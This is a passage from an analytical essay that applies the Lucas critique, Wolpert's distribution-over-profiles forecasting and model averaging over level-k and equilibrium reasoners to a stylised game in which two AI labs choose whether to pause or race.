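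Lucas himself stated several limits to his critique. He thought it was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts. Economic forecasters kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors, and this worked well for a few quarters ahead. Similarly, if no new rule is expected, a forecaster who wants to know whether a lab will pause next month can reasonably start from how often it has paused. But Lucas warned that people sometimes adjust at once. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, for instance, people immediately spend a larger share of what they have left.

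He also thought that outsiders could hope to predict how people would respond to a rule only if those people understood it. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". The pause game supports this. If A hasn't understood the new rule, it still pauses with probability 1/3, so B will switch to pausing only if it thinks A is at least 25% likely to have understood. A regulator who explains the rule privately to each lab might get less of a response than one who explains it to both in the same room.

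Past data may be enough for routine decisions. In *Practical Policy Evaluation*, Kocherlakota (2018) considers a policymaker making one more in a long series of similar decisions, such as whether to raise interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point. Kocherlakota shows that, under fairly weak conditions, the policymaker can find the best choice by applying ordinary regression to past data.

This works less well when a rule goes beyond anything in the record. Suppose regulators have cut the payoff from racing alone in small steps from 3 to 2.1. A lab that reasons like B would have raced throughout, because it pauses only when that payoff falls below 2. An analyst with these data would conclude that such rules don't work, even though another small cut, to below 2, would make B pause.

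Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, discusses an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's own strategy for evaluating policies is open to his critique. The strategy treats the government's change of policy as coming from outside the model, although people who expect the change will already have responded to it. Grossman therefore proposes modelling the government's choice as well. If the labs had thought the new rule was likely, the record of how often they paused would already include some of its effect.

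Lucas's critique gives good reason to distrust old frequencies after a major change, but it doesn't show that equilibrium will predict better. Just after a new rule takes effect, the labs are playing a new game for the first time, and in experiments behavioural models predict first plays better than equilibrium does. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) shows experimentally that an analyst can also use such a model to infer people's preferences from their first plays. This suggests that an analyst could keep using old data by estimating a lab's preferences from its past choices, assuming the new rule hasn't changed those preferences, and recalculating what the lab would choose under the rule.

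### A probability for every strategy profile

Kadane and Larkey told a player to put probabilities on a rival's choices. David Wolpert's *A Predictive Theory of Games* (2005) proposes a more general method, in which an outside forecaster puts a probability distribution over strategy profiles. A profile lists every player's mixed strategy. Wolpert compares this to a game between the forecaster and nature, in which nature's possible moves are all the ways the players might behave.

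Wolpert objects that a list of equilibria gives zero probability to every other profile and omits the equilibria's relative probabilities. A forecaster of the pause game needs them because the risk is 2% in one pure equilibrium and 10% in the other.

The players' choices are dependent in the forecast because the forecaster is unsure what the players are like. Wolpert's *Statistical prediction of the outcome of a game* gives an example that fits the two labs. The forecaster thinks the labs are equally likely to be both cautious or both bold. Each lab pauses with probability 3/4 if they are cautious and 1/4 if they are bold, and in either case they choose independently. Averaged over the two cases, the probability is 5/16 that both labs pause, 5/16 that both race, and 3/16 for each lab that it races alone. The risk is 7.5%. If the forecaster learns that A has paused, she infers that both labs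 are probably cautious, so her probability that B pauses rises from 1/2 to 5/8.

The effect grows with the number of labs. If six labs each pause independently with probability 1/2, they all pause 1.6% of the time. If they are instead either all cautious or all bold, as in Wolpert's example, they all pause 8.9% of the time.

Wolpert also argues that a forecast can look irrational even when every player is perfectly rational. Suppose the forecaster gives probability 1/2 to each of the pure equilibria. She then thinks B has a 1/2 chance of pausing. Under the original payoffs, A's best response to that chance is to race, yet she expects A to pause half the time. Wolpert concludes that limited rationality is, in this sense, unavoidable in a forecast. That seems too strong, because the labs may know which equilibrium they are in even though the forecaster doesn't. Whenever A pauses in this forecast,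 B pauses too, so pausing is A's best response, and the forecast is a correlated equilibrium.

If someone wants a single prediction instead of a distribution, Wolpert's answer depends on how they will use it. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to both labs pausing, 0.3 to both racing and 0.1 to each racing alone. A newspaper that wants the most likely outcome should print "both pause". An emergency planner might lose 10 by being unprepared if either lab races, and 1 by preparing if neither does. On average, the planner would lose 5 by planning for a pause and 0.5 by planning for a race, and so should assume that at least one lab will race.

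Wolpert and Bono, in *Distribution-Valued Solution Concepts* (2014), point out that a regulator could use such a distribution to choose between rules, even where the standard theory of designing rules gives no basis for a choice. This would help with the new rule in the pause game, which leaves the pure equilibria unchanged. If the regulator thinks the rule raises the probability that both labs pause from 0.3 to 0.6, its estimate of the risk falls from 7.6% to 5.2%, and it can compare that reduction with the rule's cost.

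The strongest objection to Wolpert's proposal is that his method for choosing the probabilities is hard to justify when the players are people. He starts from an "entropic prior", which gives a profile q an initial probability proportional to exp(αS(q)), where S(q) is the profile's entropy and α is a constant that the forecaster has to choose. Entropy is highest when the players choose completely at random. The forecaster then adjusts these probabilities for the players' payoffs and how rational she thinks they are.

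If α is 1, the entropic prior makes a profile in which both labs pause with probability 1/2 about twice as likely as one in which both pause with probability 0.9. If α is 5, it makes it about 40 times as likely. Wolpert acknowledges that choosing α is subtle and that badly chosen priors give bad results. He defends the entropic prior partly on the grounds that it has passed an enormous number of tests in physics, but those tests were on particles rather than people.

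The prior also depends on how the forecaster lists the options. If a lab can pause or race, it pauses half the time under the most random strategy. If she divides racing into "race and release" and "race in secret", it pauses a third of the time, although the lab hasn't changed. She could correct for this by giving the options unequal weights at the start, which Wolpert's formula allows. But she would then be judging directly how likely the lab is to pause, as Kadane and Larkey recommended.

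It would be hard to find out whether she had judged well, because a one-time decision produces one outcome, and almost any distribution over profiles gives that outcome some probability. Repeated experiments are a better test. Wolpert and Bono's *Predicting Behavior in Unstructured Bargaining with a Probability Distribution* (2013) starts from the fact that people in bargaining experiments reach many different agreements. An analyst can compare the predicted spread of agreements with the observed one, but can't do the same for an AI race that happens only once.

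### Averaging over models of the rival

A forecaster who doesn't know how a rival reasons can also put probabilities on several models of its reasoning and average their predictions. Banks and colleagues call this kind of doubt "concept uncertainty". In one of their examples, an analyst gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three models, in which the rival seeks an equilibrium, is a level-0 player or is a level-1 player.

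In the pause game, suppose the equilibrium seeker is equally likely to expect "both pause" or "both race". A level 1 player expects its rival to pause half the time, which is enough to make it pause under the new rule but not without it.

| Model of Lab B | Chance of pausing before the rule | Chance of pausing after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium seeker | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Level 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
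| Level 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1/3** | **2/3** |

An adviser to Lab A who used the average would recommend racing before the rule and pausing after it. The average changes only because of level 1.

A forecaster can update the weights as the rival acts. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes a simple method that adds one to a model's count each time it predicts the rival's action correctly. Bayes' theorem updates the weights more exactly. Suppose B races three times before the rule, and an equilibrium seeker always expects the same equilibrium. An equilibrium seeker who expected "both pause" would have paused, so three races rule out that possibility. A level 0 rival would race three times in a row one time in eight. The probabilities become 8/13 for level 1, 4/13 for an equilibrium seeker who expects a race, and 1/13 for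 level 0.

If nothing changes, the forecaster should now give B only a 4% chance of pausing. If the regulator then introduces the rule, and the equilibrium seeker still expects a race, that chance rises to 65%. So by averaging models, the forecaster can learn from B's past conduct and still predict a break from it, which they couldn't do by averaging B's past choices.

But the 65% is much less secure than it looks, and this is the most serious problem with the method. Level 1 and the equilibrium seeker who expects a race both predicted all of B's choices. The analyst started with 1/3 for level 1 and 1/6 for the equilibrium seeker, so level 1 will stay exactly twice as likely however many more times B races. Under the new rule, level 1 pauses and the equilibrium seeker races, so the forecast depends mostly on a ratio that the analyst chose at the start and couldn't correct from B's record.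 The true explanation for B's racing may also be missing from the list, in which case the analyst can't find it by changing the weights.

A single well-tested model may also do better than an average with weights chosen by hand. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that a model with only two parameters predicted people's choices in new games better than any of the earlier models they tested. It combines the cognitive hierarchy with noisy responses, so it also averages over players who reason to different depths, but they estimated the weights from thousands of real choices. There is no comparable set of choices by AI labs. To tell the two explanations of B's racing apart, a forecaster would need to find an earlier time when racing alone became less profitable for B and see whether B slowed down.
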